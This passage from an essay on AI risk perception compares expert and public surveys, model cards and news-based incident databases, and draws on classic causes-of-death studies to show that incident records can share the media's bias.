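O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is particularly informative about question wording because the same researchers answered two kinds of question. When they picked from a list of negative effects, their top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. When an open question asked for their single biggest worry, they most often named malicious use (10.6% of answers), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Privacy drew 4.0%, less than hype about AI (5.1%). Security drew 1.2% and fraud 0.9%.

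The fall in cybercrime may not be real, because the category for malicious use includes harm by criminals and probably includes some answers from researchers who had hacking in mind. The fall in privacy is clearer. The use of people's data ranked second on the list but made up about 5% of answers to the open question, even including the 1.1% who worried about training data. Part of that drop could arise because the list allowed several choices and the open question asked for one, and many people may consider privacy a real problem but not the biggest.

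The options listed in surveys can't explain everything, since the developers who wrote model cards had no list to choose from. But changing a survey's question could produce a gap of a few places between its ranking and an incident ranking.

### When the record has the same bias

All these tests use incident databases as the standard for judging people's perceptions of risk. This is a serious problem because the largest databases are built mostly from news, and news coverage is supposed to be what distorts people's judgement.

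Consider three failures with invented numbers:

| Failure | Times it happens | Share the press reports | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a customer a false answer | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Software unfairly rejects a job applicant | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Criminals use a deepfake to steal money | 100 | 50% | 50 |

A risk manager who follows the news would rank fraud first, unfair rejection second and false answers last. That ranking matches the database but reverses the true order. A colleague who relies on the company's complaints log might get the order right, but anyone who checked that ranking against the database would conclude that it was backwards.

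Causes of death show the same problem with real numbers. If nobody in Oregon had kept death certificates and a researcher had compiled a database of deaths from the local newspaper instead, it would contain 278 homicides and 49 deaths from heart disease. The people in the experiment thought heart disease killed about three times as many people as homicide. By that database, they would seem to have badly underrated homicide. In reality, heart disease killed 39 times as many, so they had underrated heart disease.

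Across all the causes of death, people's estimates were poor, but they tracked the true numbers better than the newspaper counts did. Adjusting the estimates to match the newspaper would have made them worse. Practitioners who disagree with a news-based database may likewise be closer to the truth than the database is. We can't check this for AI because there is no record of AI harms comparable to death certificates.

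Agreement is also hard to interpret. The seven MIT domains rank in almost the same order in developers' model cards and the AI Incident Database, with discrimination and unreliable systems prominent in both. Developers may know what goes wrong, or they and the database's contributors may have read the same stories about biased algorithms. Shared reading can't be the whole explanation, because the model cards would then mention fraud more often, but it could account for a good part of the match.

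Disagreement is a little more informative about causes, because if developers and the database draw on the same news and still differ, something other than the news must be affecting at least one of them. For fraud, the most likely cause is the developers' view of what their job covers. The disagreement doesn't establish whether the developers' ranking or the database's is more accurate.

Records that don't depend on press coverage are a better check. When Ontario's procurement agency tested AI note-takers, all 20 of the systems it later approved had made mistakes. Errors of diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason for recalling AI medical devices in the United States. Because the press didn't select these cases, they support executives' worry about inaccuracy more strongly than a matching share of database entries would. The prominence of fraud does not yet have such support,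 because it rests on databases that draw mainly on the press. Figures from banks or the police could provide it if they recorded whether the criminals had used AI.

### Does knowing more change the ranking?

People who know more about a subject seem to make somewhat fewer mistakes about risk, but their mistakes are much the same. Lichtenstein and colleagues recruited League members as examples of the best-informed citizens in town. The members picked the more common cause of death from a pair 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the students. The two groups found the same pairs hard and misjudged them in the same direction, and their results correlated at 0.93.

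O'Donovan and colleagues found something similar for AI. They compared the researchers they surveyed with people in the UK who had answered some of the same questions in a 2023 government survey. The two groups picked the same top three harms from a list, but disagreed far more about benefits. Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. More than a third of the public expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, while under 1% of the researchers did.

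Expertise therefore seems to affect how favourably people view AI more than which harms they pick. The evidence is only moderate. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered about a year later than the public, and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. People who work on AI also have reasons other than knowledge to think well of it. The two groups may agree about harms because they followed the same news.

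Researchers also disagree with one another, despite their technical knowledge. Those who thought human-level general AI was inevitable were about five times as likely as other researchers to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry, and much less likely to name hype. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% and 4%). These differences probably reflect beliefs, values and experience more than technical knowledge.

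Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied 960 US adults, nearly all of whom used generative AI. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, many of them based on recorded incidents. About half read only how somebody was using the chatbot and were asked what could go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong and rated how likely it was in real life.

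Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named poor-quality output (28%) or hallucination (27%), both of which users can see for themselves. They rarely mentioned malicious use, although it was the most common failure in the same researchers' earlier study of 499 incidents. The public therefore seems to overlook misuse much as developers do, which casts doubt on the idea that developers leave it out only because it isn't their job. However, the study's design may have contributed, because most scenarios asked people to imagine that they were the user, and few people imagine themselves using AI maliciously.

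The people who read about a failure, by contrast, tended to rate failures in how people use AI as more likely than technical ones. Everyone who read about students using the chatbot to write their essays called it very likely. Li and colleagues suggest that people had seen such failures in the news. That could be right, but students do use chatbots to write their essays, so people with accurate knowledge would have given the same rating.

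These answers suggest that personal experience influences which failures people think of unprompted, while news or general knowledge influences how likely a failure seems once somebody describes it.

### Warnings and incident records

Telling people about the bias does not seem to correct it. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 56 students 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier students had badly misjudged. They showed each student the earlier answers, explained that these were wrong, and worked through three examples with the correct figures. They also warned 29 of the students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgements. The warned students improved on the earlier answer 53.8% of the time, and the others 52.4%. A talk about the availability heuristic will probably not improve a risk committee's judgements much either.

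The researchers thought that breaking a question into parts was more promising. A manager who doesn't know how many wrong answers a chatbot gives might know that it handles 200,000 questions a year, and could have staff check a random 500. If ten of those are wrong, the manager can estimate a yearly total of about 4,000 without relying on anyone's memory of examples.

In Li and colleagues' study, people who read a scenario named much the same harms whether or not they had also read what actually went wrong. Both groups recognised, for instance, that asking a chatbot for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy might end in injury. A concrete description of how staff will use a system may therefore prompt people to foresee many of its harms, even without a past incident. But only about 20 members of the public read each version of a scenario, and nobody asked them to rank the risks.

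A researcher could test whether incident records change practitioners' priorities by giving a summary of recorded incidents to a randomly chosen half of a group of risk managers, then asking the whole group to rank the same risks. If only the managers who read the summary put fraud at the top, the summary would have influenced them. But if it came from a database built on news reports, it could also have made their ranking less accurate.
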